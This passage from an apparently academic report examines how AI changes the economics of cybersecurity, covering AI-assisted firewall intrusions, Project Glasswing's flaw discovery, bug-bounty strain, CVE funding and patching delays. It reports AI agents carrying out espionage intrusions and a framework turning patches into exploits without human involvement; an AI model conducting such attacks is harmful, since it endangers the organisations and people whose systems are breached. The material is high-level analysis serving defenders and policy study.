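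### AI-enabled campaigns in 2025 and 2026

One documented campaign fits the theory fairly well. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that one Russian-speaking criminal, or a very small group, broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker had only low to moderate skill but used commercial AI services to write tools and plan attacks. The attacker got in through weak passwords and control panels left open to the internet, and exploited no flaw in the firewalls themselves. The attacker seems to have found victims by automated scanning, without targeting any particular industry.

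In this campaign, scanning for badly protected firewalls took very little effort per device, but working through a victim's internal network still took time and often failed. When the attacker met stronger defences there, they moved on to softer targets. This may be displacement, although an attacker who was scanning so widely might have tried the softer targets anyway. In either case, ordinary precautions still worked against someone who depended on AI and could not adapt when the AI's plans failed. The 600 devices are not 600 organisations, since some belonged to the same owner or to a company that managed networks for others.

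In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the user's intent and skill, how far the AI model could help, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

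In this sample, AI did more to lower the one-off cost of an attack than the cost per victim. About 69% of the accounts used it to develop tools, mostly malware, which attackers can reuse. Only 6.5% used it to move through a victim's network, which attackers have to do anew for each victim. But in the second half of the year, users asked for somewhat less help building tools and more help working inside networks. Guru and colleagues also describe an espionage campaign, made public in November 2025, in which an AI agent carried out long stretches of the attacks on its own. The targets included governments and critical infrastructure in several countries. Humans set the direction and controlled the final theft of data.

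These figures are weak evidence about attackers in general. Guru and colleagues selected accounts they knew enough about to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. They also had no comparable group of attackers working without AI.

More recent evidence suggests that the number of victims is straining incident responders. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) reported in November that companies had been phoning one man, Greg Davison, all weekend after AI-enabled attacks. When he turned to specialist incident response firms, they had no room for more work. This is one man's experience, but it points to an effect that the models above leave out. When many firms suffer breaches at once, they compete for the same experts, so a breach at one can delay another's recovery.

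It is harder to say whether small organisations are attacked more often than they used to be. AWS counted devices, and Guru and colleagues counted attackers' accounts, so neither measured how often victims of different sizes are attacked. The case that small and poorly defended organisations face a growing danger still rests mainly on economic reasoning.

### Organisations with old systems and few staff

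*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes that case in detail, focusing on what it calls trailing-edge organisations, which depend on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install updates. In a UK government survey it cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (which requires a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

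According to the paper, many of these organisations were taking a reasonable risk. Attacks required skilled people, who were scarce, and many of them preferred well-paid software jobs to crime. A firm that was unlikely to attract attention could therefore spend little on security and usually avoid a serious attack. Each year without one made its budget seem large enough.

AI changes the odds by doing work that used to need a person and by allowing people with less skill to launch attacks. The paper adds a third effect, on the risk of punishment, which also discourages attacks. Investigators identify attackers partly from reused code, working hours and other habits, and AI may hide these traces. The FortiGate case casts some doubt on this last effect, because the attacker left plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server, where Amazon's researchers found them. Herley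 also argues that very large-scale attacks are hard to keep secret.

In theory, organisations that face more attacks should buy more protection. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that many will do so only after suffering serious damage. Its example is the credit agency Equifax, from which attackers took records on about 148 million Americans in 2017. An internal audit years earlier had found eight deficiencies in how the company handled updates, and a direct competitor had already suffered a similar attack. Equifax had a security executive and a staffed IT department, but it did not carry out the audit's recommendations in time.

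Equifax's failure seems to have come from poor organisation and from treating security as one priority among many. The company had enough money, and nothing suggests that it was relying on other companies' security. A small utility may fail to respond because it has no one to do the work. Cheaper attacks give both organisations more reason to protect themselves but do not make them able to do so. Weak defence among trailing-edge organisations is therefore poor evidence of free-riding.

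### What more attempts can achieve against one target

Making more attempts may help attackers less than it seems. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) considers a target with several layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and intrusion detection. If an attacker repeats the same technique, a defence that stops it once will usually stop it every time, so a thousand identical attempts achieve little more than one. AI could change this by varying each attempt.

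Suppose there are n layers, each of which fails against a given attempt with probability p, and an attacker needs to get past all of them. If N attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

With ten layers of defence that each fail half the time, a single attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. A thousand identical attempts have the same chance, because they all succeed or fail together, but a thousand independent ones give the attacker a 62% chance of at least one success. With twenty layers, the attacker would need about a million independent attempts, a thousand times as many, for the same chance. Lohn concludes that a modest number of extra or better defences can make up for an exponential increase in attacks.

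This is less reassuring for an organisation with few layers. If the print shop has two layers that each fail half the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will get through 94% of the time. The layers must also fail independently. If one administrator's password opens several, they amount to a single layer. Many of the FortiGate victims protected their firewalls with only a weak password, and the attackers then obtained more passwords for the network behind the firewall from its settings.

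Lohn's calculation also concerns many attempts on one target, whereas the trailing-edge argument concerns a few attempts on each of many targets. An attacker who uses the same simple technique on 100,000 organisations gains nothing from repeating it on a well-defended bank, but will find every organisation that is vulnerable to it. Both arguments can therefore be right, because cheap attacks could make little difference to the bank but a large difference to the print shop.

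Attackers may also learn from failure. Lohn models this by assuming that a broken layer stays broken until the defender notices the attack and repairs everything. If there are n layers and each attempt has a chance p of breaking one, the attacker needs about n(1 − p)/p attempts, each of which carries some risk of detection. With 15 layers that take about 20 attempts each to break, and a 5% chance of detecting each attempt, the chance that any of 100,000 separate attackers gets through is less than 5%. Doubling any one of the number of layers, the attempts needed per layer or the detection rate would cut that chance to one or two in a hundred million.

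By the same formula, if the print shop had three such layers and a 1% chance of detecting each attempt, a single attacker would get through unnoticed 56% of the time. An AI monitoring tool that raised the detection rate to 10% would cut this to about 0.2%. The print shop would get much of that benefit itself, so it has little reason to wait for others to pay if it can afford the tool and has someone to act on the alerts.

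## Finding and reporting flaws in shared software

A monitoring tool mainly protects the organisation that pays for it, but a print shop that uses shared software benefits from a search for flaws in it just as much if a stranger pays. Once someone has reported a flaw and the vendor has released a patch, finding the same flaw again adds nothing. Discovery is therefore close to a best-shot good, meaning one whose supply depends on the largest single effort rather than the total effort.

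A better tool can find flaws that a weaker one misses even after millions of runs. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an AI model found two old flaws in early 2026. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. The other had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it.

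The fit is inexact because two equally good searches may find partly different flaws, as in the example of the audit that defenders could buy in several passes.

### From discovery to public record

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes what usually happens when a researcher finds a flaw in shared software, such as the remote-access software used by the utility, the hospital and the bank. The researcher tells the vendor privately, often allowing 90 days for a fix before making the details public. An organisation authorised by the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme reserves an identifier for the flaw and publishes a record when the flaw becomes public. Large vendors issue identifiers for their own products, and independent issuers cover the rest, so a researcher can publish a flaw even if the vendor never answers. The US National Vulnerability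 Database then adds a severity score and a list of affected products.

| Step | Who does the work | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Vendor's staff, outside researchers, AI companies | The vendor, through salaries and bounties, or the searchers themselves |
| Checking the report and writing a fix | The vendor, or volunteers who maintain free software | The vendor, or the volunteers, sometimes with help from foundations |
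| Identifier and public record | The issuer and the CVE programme | The issuer for its own work, the US government for the programme |
| Severity score and affected products | NIST | The US government |
| Credit to the finder | The vendor | Almost free |

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid report of a flaw. Researchers aren't paid for searches that find nothing, so the bounty has to cover those searches too. If a search costs a researcher $400 and has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw, the bounty must be at least $4,000 for the researcher to break even on average. A vendor that would lose only $3,000 from the flaw won't offer that much, even if its users would lose $50,000.

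People outside the vendor find most software flaws. Of the 176,384 flaws that received CVE identifiers between January 2024 and October 2026, Mosk attributes 52.6% to individual researchers, 16.5% to other organisations and 4.0% to the vendors' own teams, with the finders of the remaining 27.0% unknown. The vendors' share is probably an underestimate, since many vendors do not credit their own staff.

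Researchers who report flaws usually earn much less than criminals who exploit them. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model the two as competing to find a flaw first, where the chance of winning depends on skill. Suppose a researcher gains 20 from being first, an equally skilled criminal gains 100, and examining a vendor's secret code costs 30. Then only the criminal searches. If the vendor publishes the code and the cost falls to zero, both search and the researcher wins half the time.

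Park and Park prove that, with enough searchers, flaws in closed systems are more likely than flaws in open ones to reach criminals first. Vendors can therefore attract well-meaning researchers by paying them more or by lowering the cost of searching, for instance by promising not to sue. AI may have a similar effect. If it cut the cost of examining the secret code from 30 to 5, the researcher would join the search, because a 50% chance of gaining 20 is worth 10, which is more than the cost.

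### When finding a flaw helps

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), the computer scientist Eric Rescorla questioned whether searching for flaws does much good. A flaw does no harm while nobody knows about it. Publishing it helps users who install the patch, but it also shows attackers how to break into the systems of users who don't. The search is therefore worthwhile only if attackers were likely to find the same flaw themselves. If software contains so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one, removing a few makes little difference to attackers. Rescorla examined how quickly people had found flaws in several operating systems and saw no clear sign that the flaws were running out.

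Suppose a flaw causes 100 in damage if attackers find it first. If a defender finds it first and publishes it with a patch, attacks on users who are slow to install the patch cause 5. Even if searching is free, the defender's discovery reduces expected damage only if attackers would otherwise have had more than a 5% chance of finding the flaw.

| Flaws in the program | Flaws attackers would find | Chance they would find a given flaw | Average effect of a defender's discovery |
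|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | Adds 4 to the damage |
| 1,000 | 200 | 20% | Prevents 15 |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | Prevents 45 |

Better AI tools for attackers would move a program from the first row towards the second, which would weaken Rescorla's objection. Better tools for defenders might eventually move it towards the third row, if they remove flaws faster than programmers add them.

Some evidence suggests that searchers now find the same flaws. VulnCheck, a security company that tracks known flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The ledger marked two findings as duplicates in September 2026 and more than 1,600 in November. If all of these are among the 7,349 findings listed individually, more than a fifth were duplicates. VulnCheck had predicted in September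 that overlaps would grow as findings waited to reach maintainers. But the overlap appears to be mainly with other people who report flaws, and attackers may search different software or look for different weaknesses.

### Project Glasswing

The largest effort so far to pay for AI searches of shared software is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's launch partners were the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations could also use the model to search their own software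 and open-source software.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash. The Linux Foundation passed $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which support open-source security, and the Apache Software Foundation received the other $1.5 million. Partners agreed to share as much as they could of what they learned.

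Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), stated on 22 May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found using a weaker Anthropic model on an earlier version.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic thus chose partners partly by how much a breach would harm others, which private security budgets tend to leave out.

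In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. Open Source For You's *Anthropic Pledges US$35M To Secure Open Source Software With AI* reports that this money also comes as credits for Anthropic's models. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a wider programme with three levels of access, which security professionals can apply for. It also started a free scanning service for open-source projects. That month, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the partners' discoveries had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

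According to Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), its models had produced 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, including some flaws that nobody had reviewed, and the projects had patched 629. Human checking delayed the reports, and maintainers lacked time to fix the flaws reported to them.

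Critics doubt both Anthropic's figures and how much the project has achieved. VulnCheck counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since the dashboard counts any patch that arrives after a report, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*. VulnCheck also traced 442 published CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, a count that Poireault (2026) repeated in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Only two of the 442 had been exploited. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic asked for trust without releasing details, and called the project "a fantastic PR move".

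The figure of 442 leaves out flaws that partners found in their own products, so it does not measure the whole project. The more serious weakness is that, at launch, Anthropic offered 25 times as much support in credits as in cash. Credits pay for searching, which AI has made much cheaper, but a volunteer project cannot use them to hire someone to check reports.

### What early access changed

Mosk used the launch to measure the effect of access to a better AI model. The study compares 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms barred Chinese firms from all its models, so none could join later. They could use Chinese AI models, but these did considerably worse in independent tests of cyber tasks.

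The data combine the CVE list with the US and Chinese national databases and cover 177,104 flaws. Mosk assigned each flaw to the firm whose product it affected, and compared the six months before the launch with the six months after. If disclosures at both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, any extra growth at the Glasswing firms is the effect of access. The two groups' trends did not differ significantly before the launch, and a test with an imaginary launch a year earlier found no effect.

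Flaw disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. This is about 36 more flaws per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. The size of the overall effect depends on which comparison is used.

| Comparison group | Estimated rise in disclosures at Glasswing firms |
|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | 120% |
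| 27 named Chinese technology firms | 90% |
| Chinese and Russian firms | 120% |
| 26 large firms from other countries, to May 2026 only | 40% |

Adding Russian firms changes almost nothing because the comparison includes only nine, with ten flaws between them. The 40% is lower partly because it covers only the first two months, before the June expansion could give the comparison firms access. Mosk's monthly estimates relative to Chinese firms were also smaller in those two months than later.

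The increase does not seem to come from firms releasing old reports they had held back. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. The average Glasswing firm published 32 flaws a month found by its own staff, up from 4, and fixed the flaws reported to it as quickly as before.

Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with at least one flaw in 2024. None had access to the model through Glasswing. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than one with no such background, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. Researchers were no more likely to stop reporting altogether, so they seem to have moved to software where they did not have to compete with the vendors' new tool.

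These percentages describe small changes per researcher. The 981 researchers who had worked mostly on Glasswing firms' code each found about one fewer flaw there every two years, and about one more in other vendors' code every three years. Other vendors therefore gained roughly 30 reports a month from them, compared with about 470 extra disclosures a month at the Glasswing firms. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch. Total reports from outsiders to the Glasswing firms still roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024.

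Attackers did not appear to benefit from the additional disclosures. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese firms, about two thirds of the earlier rate of 1.4%. Most of the fall was in zero-day flaws.

But the number of exploited flaws did not change after the launch. Of the new flaws the 13 Glasswing firms published each month, attackers still exploited about 6.5 within three months of publication. That is 1.7% if the firms publish 377 flaws a month and 0.8% if they publish 845, so the exploited share can fall even when attackers exploit just as many flaws.

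Mosk therefore does not claim that access prevented attacks. Attackers were not using the added flaws, which is also what we would expect if Rescorla's objection were correct. They might have found those flaws later, and many of the zero-day exploits used in 2026 probably dated from before the launch, so a benefit could take longer to appear. The results are evidence against the fear that more disclosures would quickly lead to many more attacks, but this evidence is limited because the counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

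### Whether the large vendors were free-riding

With a better tool, large vendors' own staff found eight times as many flaws in their products. The tool would have made little difference to their efforts if the vendors had been content to let outsiders do the searching. A vendor has good reasons to search its own code, since it can recover the cost through its prices and loses customers if its products fail. The result supports Dourado's view that a seller can sometimes provide a shared benefit without government help.

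It does not show how much the vendors would have spent without help, because Anthropic's credits covered much of their early use of the model and they mainly had to pay staff to check the results and write fixes. It also does not show that they spent enough. A vendor may stop searching when finding another flaw is no longer worthwhile for its own business, even if users would still gain from further searching.

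Free-riding is more likely in open-source software, where thousands of firms use the same code and none of them owns it. There is a hint of this in Mosk's study, where leaving out the Linux Foundation, which represents shared open-source code, raises the estimated effect of access from 120% to about 140%. The Foundation's disclosures therefore grew much less than the average partner's, if at all. But this is only one organisation, and it may have lacked people to handle reports rather than willingness to search.

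In a best-shot group, it makes sense for the outside researchers to move to other code, because they gain little by looking for flaws they expect the vendor to find first. Smaller vendors benefit when the researchers turn to their products, although these vendors paid nothing for the model that caused the change. The benefit depends on whether they can check the reports they receive and fix the flaws.

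The study supports only limited conclusions about defenders in general because Anthropic selected some of the world's largest software producers. A small vendor with the same model might find thousands of possible flaws and have nobody to examine them. The study is also limited because Mosk observed when vendors released fixes but not whether users installed them.

### AI-written reports and bug bounties

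Bug bounties rely on reports taking some effort to write. AI removed much of that effort before it became good at finding flaws, and maintainers began receiving detailed reports of problems that did not exist. If a false report costs $1 to produce and has a 1% chance of earning a $500 bounty, sending it brings in $5 on average, while others spend hours reading it.

Security reports that describe no real vulnerability can take a small team many hours to review, as happened with curl, an open-source program that transfers data over the internet. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that only about 5% of that year's security reports described real vulnerabilities, and that about 20% looked like worthless AI output. Each report took three or four people half an hour or more. At that rate, the team worked at least 30 hours in total for every real vulnerability reported.

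The curl project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. It had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. Ending the payments removes the financial incentive to send false reports, but also the incentive to search carefully for real flaws. The bounty helped fund searches that benefited everyone who uses curl, so users lose out unless someone else does the searching.

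Better models have since improved the reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, and that maintainers who used to receive mostly worthless AI reports now receive high-quality ones. The service, OSS Scanner, sends free reports to projects that sign up, without waiting for human review.

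According to VulnCheck, curl had published 34 of the scanner's reports by November. The project had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had yet to assess nine. It confirmed 24% of the 25 reports it assessed, which is much better than 5% but far below the 94% that outside firms confirmed among the findings they reviewed for Anthropic. The rates are not directly comparable, because the 94% includes real bugs that a maintainer may decide not to treat as a security problem. Curl has also been heavily examined, so serious flaws may be hard to find.

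Removing human review shifts part of the work of discovery from Anthropic to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* therefore recommends the service to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It also favours established projects with many users. These criteria avoid overwhelming volunteers with reports, but they exclude some of the projects least able to search for flaws themselves. A free scan does not solve those projects' lack of resources.

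Large vendors can handle false reports more easily because they have paid staff to sort them. They may also need outsiders less if their own AI searches find the same flaws. Mosk takes recent changes in bounty prices as a sign that the returns to outside research have fallen, though nobody has measured by how much.

### The shared catalogue of flaws

Everyone in this process relies on shared names for flaws. When a vendor announces a patch, the flaw's CVE identifier lets the hospital's scanning software recognise it and lets the bank tell a supplier exactly which flaw it is worried about. The CVE catalogue is a public good that covers even the products of the Chinese firms Anthropic excluded from using its models. Of the 2,099 flaws in Chinese firms' products published in the year to September 2026, 94% had a CVE identifier and an entry in the National Vulnerability Database.

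The US government pays for most of the shared work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) funds the CVE programme through a contract with MITRE, the non-profit that runs it. NIST operates the National Vulnerability Database with public money. Vendors and other issuers cover the cost of preparing their own records.

This arrangement nearly broke down in April 2025, when MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. CISA then extended the contract for eleven months. Several members of the programme's board announced a new non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to make the catalogue less dependent on one government. The European Union opened its own vulnerability database a month later, to meet a legal requirement that predated MITRE's warning.

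The foundation's appearance suggests that some of the catalogue's users had been free-riding in the strict sense. They had left the job to the US government while it paid, and began to prepare an alternative when it looked as if the payments might stop. But announcing a foundation costs less than funding a catalogue for years, so the announcement does not show that they would have replaced the whole programme. Several competing catalogues might also be worse than one, because if each used its own identifiers, the hospital would have to work out which entries described the same flaw.

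The CVE programme outlasted the extension. On 28 October 2026 its list held 397,187 published records, and by early November VulnCheck had counted 93,450 from that year. The programme still depends on public funding, which is a weakness because a government that pays for a worldwide benefit has reason to consider mainly its own citizens' share.

The National Vulnerability Database has had more trouble keeping up. NIST sharply slowed its analysis of new flaws in early 2024, which created a large backlog. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that NIST has since limited which records it analyses in detail. The details can be slow to arrive. In Mosk's data, only 71% of the Glasswing firms' flaws published after the June expansion had a list of affected products in the database on 10 September 2026. By 28 October, 93% did.

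Such a delay most affects organisations that rely on free data. The bank can pay a commercial service to work out which of its systems a new flaw affects, while the water utility may have to wait for NIST. If the public database falls further behind, timely information about flaws will become more of a club good, available mainly to defenders who can afford a subscription.

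## Writing fixes and installing them

Once someone has found a flaw in shared software, a developer has to write a fix, and then every organisation that runs the software has to install it. A hospital benefits as much from a fix that a stranger writes as from one it pays for, so it can leave the writing to others. But it has to install the fix itself, because an update on a bank's servers doesn't protect the hospital's. If the two networks are connected, an intruder can reach both through whichever one installs the fix last.

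### Known flaws without a fix

An open-source project's maintainers check reports, write fixes and release new versions. Alpha Omega, a programme that pays for open-source security, calls them "too-often-unpaid volunteers". Suppose the maintainers of the remote-access software can spend 30 hours a month on security, and each flaw takes 10 hours to fix.

| Real flaws reported each month | Fixed each month | Share fixed | Known but unfixed after a year |
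|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 50% | 36 |
| 20 | 3 | 15% | 204 |

Sistany calls the share of flaws that get fixed "coverage" and argues that coverage when a product ships, rather than discovery, now limits how secure software can be. Anthropic's public dashboard shows that by November 2026, open-source projects had patched only 12% of the flaws the company had reported to them, although some of the reports were recent.

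The software in the last row of the table contains no more flaws than the software in the second, but its maintainers know about more of them. Sistany gives several reasons why this still matters. A list of confirmed, unfixed flaws is more useful to a thief than the source code, because it saves the thief from searching for them. The vendor also knows about the flaws while the buyer does not, so the price can't reflect them. And the flaws left on the list may be worse than average, because developers make the easy fixes first, and the harder ones often involve the basic design of a system, where a mistake can expose everything built on it. Sistany concedes that some flaws that attackers prize are easy to fix.

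Coverage can be a misleading measure of security because a vendor can raise it by searching less. Sistany therefore wants vendors to publish what they searched and how, along with the result. No vendor publishes its coverage at release, so the best available data are about a later step, installing fixes that already exist.

### What a report costs its recipient

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) divides the work of dealing with a flaw into five parts: producing a possible finding, checking it, showing what harm it could do, preparing a fix with tests, and having the maintainer review and release the fix. AI has greatly reduced the work in the first part, but the others still take a lot of expert time.

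Their main example is a search of the Firefox browser in early 2026. An Anthropic model examined nearly 6,000 files in two weeks, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 of them, about one in five, as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic did not disclose the cost, but Pesoli and colleagues estimate what a search of this size might cost. If an expert who charges $100 to $250 an hour spends between half an hour and two hours on each report, checking all 112 costs between $5,600 and $56,000. For illustration, they put the cost of running the model at $5,000 to $20,000, so checking the reports could easily cost more.

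A fix is a public good, but an hour that a maintainer spends on one report can't be spent on another. Someone who sends unchecked reports does only the work of producing them and leaves the checking to the maintainer, which is a harmful spillover. Suppose one report in five is real and each report takes an hour to check. The maintainers in the example then spend five hours on checking and 10 on repair for every flaw they fix, so they complete two fixes in their 30 hours. If the finder instead checks the reports and supplies tested patches that take two hours each to review and release, the maintainers can complete 15 fixes in the same time.

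Pesoli and colleagues propose to judge such work by the number of accepted fixes per maintainer-hour. In the example, unchecked reports yield 0.07 and tested patches 0.5. They recommend that companies run AI searches on the open-source code they depend on, check the results themselves and send maintainers patches that are ready to review. Counting accepted fixes per maintainer-hour would discourage finders from sending large numbers of poor reports. But it could also favour small, easy fixes over the difficult ones that worry Sistany, so funders would also need to count fixes by severity.

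The proposal also has a free-rider problem, since a bank that did this would pay the whole cost of work that benefits every other user.

### Who pays for open-source security

Companies have tended to pay for open-source security after a crisis. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which much of the web used to encrypt traffic. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Technology companies then pledged several million dollars through the Linux Foundation. Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a volunteer-maintained logging tool used in a vast number of business programs. Two months later, Google and Microsoft backed the launch of Alpha-Omega.

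These cases look like free-riding, but ignorance probably played a part as well. Many companies did not know their systems contained Log4j until they had to search for it, and a company can't deliberately leave others to pay for software it doesn't know it uses.

AWS reports that Alpha-Omega's grants pay for full-time security engineers, audits and better release tools. By March 2026, Alpha-Omega had made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million. That month the Linux Foundation (2026) announced another $12.5 million from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, which Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) will manage. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists $5.8 million invested in 14 critical projects. These sums may overlap, because Alpha-Omega is part of OpenSSF. Anthropic's donations for Project Glasswing are additional.

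Governments also pay to maintain open-source software. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which treats this software as public infrastructure, had committed more than €20 million in federal money to about 60 projects by late 2024.

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024), in *The Value of Open Source Software*, estimated that rewriting the world's widely used open-source code from scratch would cost $4.15 billion. If the code did not exist and each company that uses it had to write its own version, the cost would be $8.8 trillion. The $12.5 million grant is 0.3% of the first figure and about 0.00014% of the second.

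The comparison shows how much companies get for free, but not how much they should spend on security, which depends on how much damage the next dollar would prevent. Grants are also only part of what companies contribute, since many employ people to work on open-source code. Comparing the joint grant with private spending is more informative. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Google paid more than $17 million in 2025 in rewards for reports of flaws, largely in its own products. This was more than the seven donors gave in their joint grant.

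The list of donors fits the theory of free-riding fairly well. Alpha-Omega's backers are the seven donors and the bank Citi. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and Google DeepMind to Google, so six separate companies support a programme that benefits almost every organisation with a computer. As in the total-effort model, those with the most to gain relative to their costs pay. The AI companies among them also have another reason to contribute, since their models produce many of the reports that overload maintainers.

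An organization missing from the list is free-riding only if it would pay if the technology companies stopped. A large bank might, but a small hospital probably would not.

More money may not bring more fixes quickly. When the Linux Foundation announced the grant, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, said that money alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing for security teams. He expected OpenSSF's staff to help by sorting and processing reports. New engineers need time to learn a project's code before they can judge a difficult fix, and the maintainers who could teach them are already overworked.

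### Published fixes as a guide for attackers

A fix shows attackers where the flaw was. They have always been able to compare the old and new versions of a program, but the work took skill and time, and that delay gave users a chance to install the fix.

AI has shortened the delay. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. It also reports that Google counted 141 flaws that attackers had exploited in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds.

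Google attributed the rise mainly to the rapid exploitation of known flaws, not to a flood of zero-day flaws. Its researchers suggested that attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and public announcements than to search for new flaws. In one case, a security company's AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software. Within four days of the flaw's disclosure, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and by the end of the week five more groups were too.

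In November, Google reported the first case it had seen of attackers using an AI system to turn patches into exploits with no human involvement. The system worked on popular web software, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Google found victims' data on the operator's server. Two months earlier, it had reported not yet seeing fully autonomous attacks of this kind.

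Riley also describes a campaign against organisations that used PaperCut's software for managing printers. Some attackers had exploited flaws in the software before disclosure. Security researchers then used AI to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. The campaign, which probably relied on AI-written exploits, had begun by the fourth day and went on to hit hundreds of organisations.

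Each published fix therefore puts systems that lack it at risk sooner than it used to. For flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, Sistany reports that between 60% and 70% of affected systems remain unpatched after a week. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% are still unpatched after four weeks. If a working exploit spreads after one week instead of four, almost twice as many systems will be vulnerable to it, even if nobody has become slower at installing updates. These figures start from the day a US agency listed the flaw as exploited, so they only approximate what happens after a patch is released.

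This strengthens Rescorla's case against searching for flaws. In the earlier example, publishing a flaw reduced expected damage only if attackers had more than a 5% chance of finding it themselves. If faster exploits double the damage to users who are slow to install the patch, that chance must exceed 10%. Better AI tools probably also make attackers more likely to find flaws themselves, so defenders may still benefit from looking for them. But defenders gain less from each discovery if users install the fix slowly.

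Faster installation does not help against attacks that come before the fix. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* reports that the first attack comes, on average, seven days before the patch is released. This may not be typical, however, because a few flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months would skew the average. Pesoli and colleagues cite VulnCheck's finding that, of the flaws first known to be exploited in 2025, about 29% were exploited on or before the day they were published. For the other 71%, users had at least some time to act.

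### Why organisations install fixes late

The most detailed data come from Verizon's annual study of data breaches. For the 2026 edition, the security company Qualys supplied more than a billion records on flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The table combines figures from Abbasi and Sistany. An instance is one flaw on one system.

| Known exploited flaws | 2024 | 2025 |
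|---|---|---|
| Instances to fix | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Instances still open after four weeks | 27% | 35% |
| Flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Flaws left entirely untouched | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |

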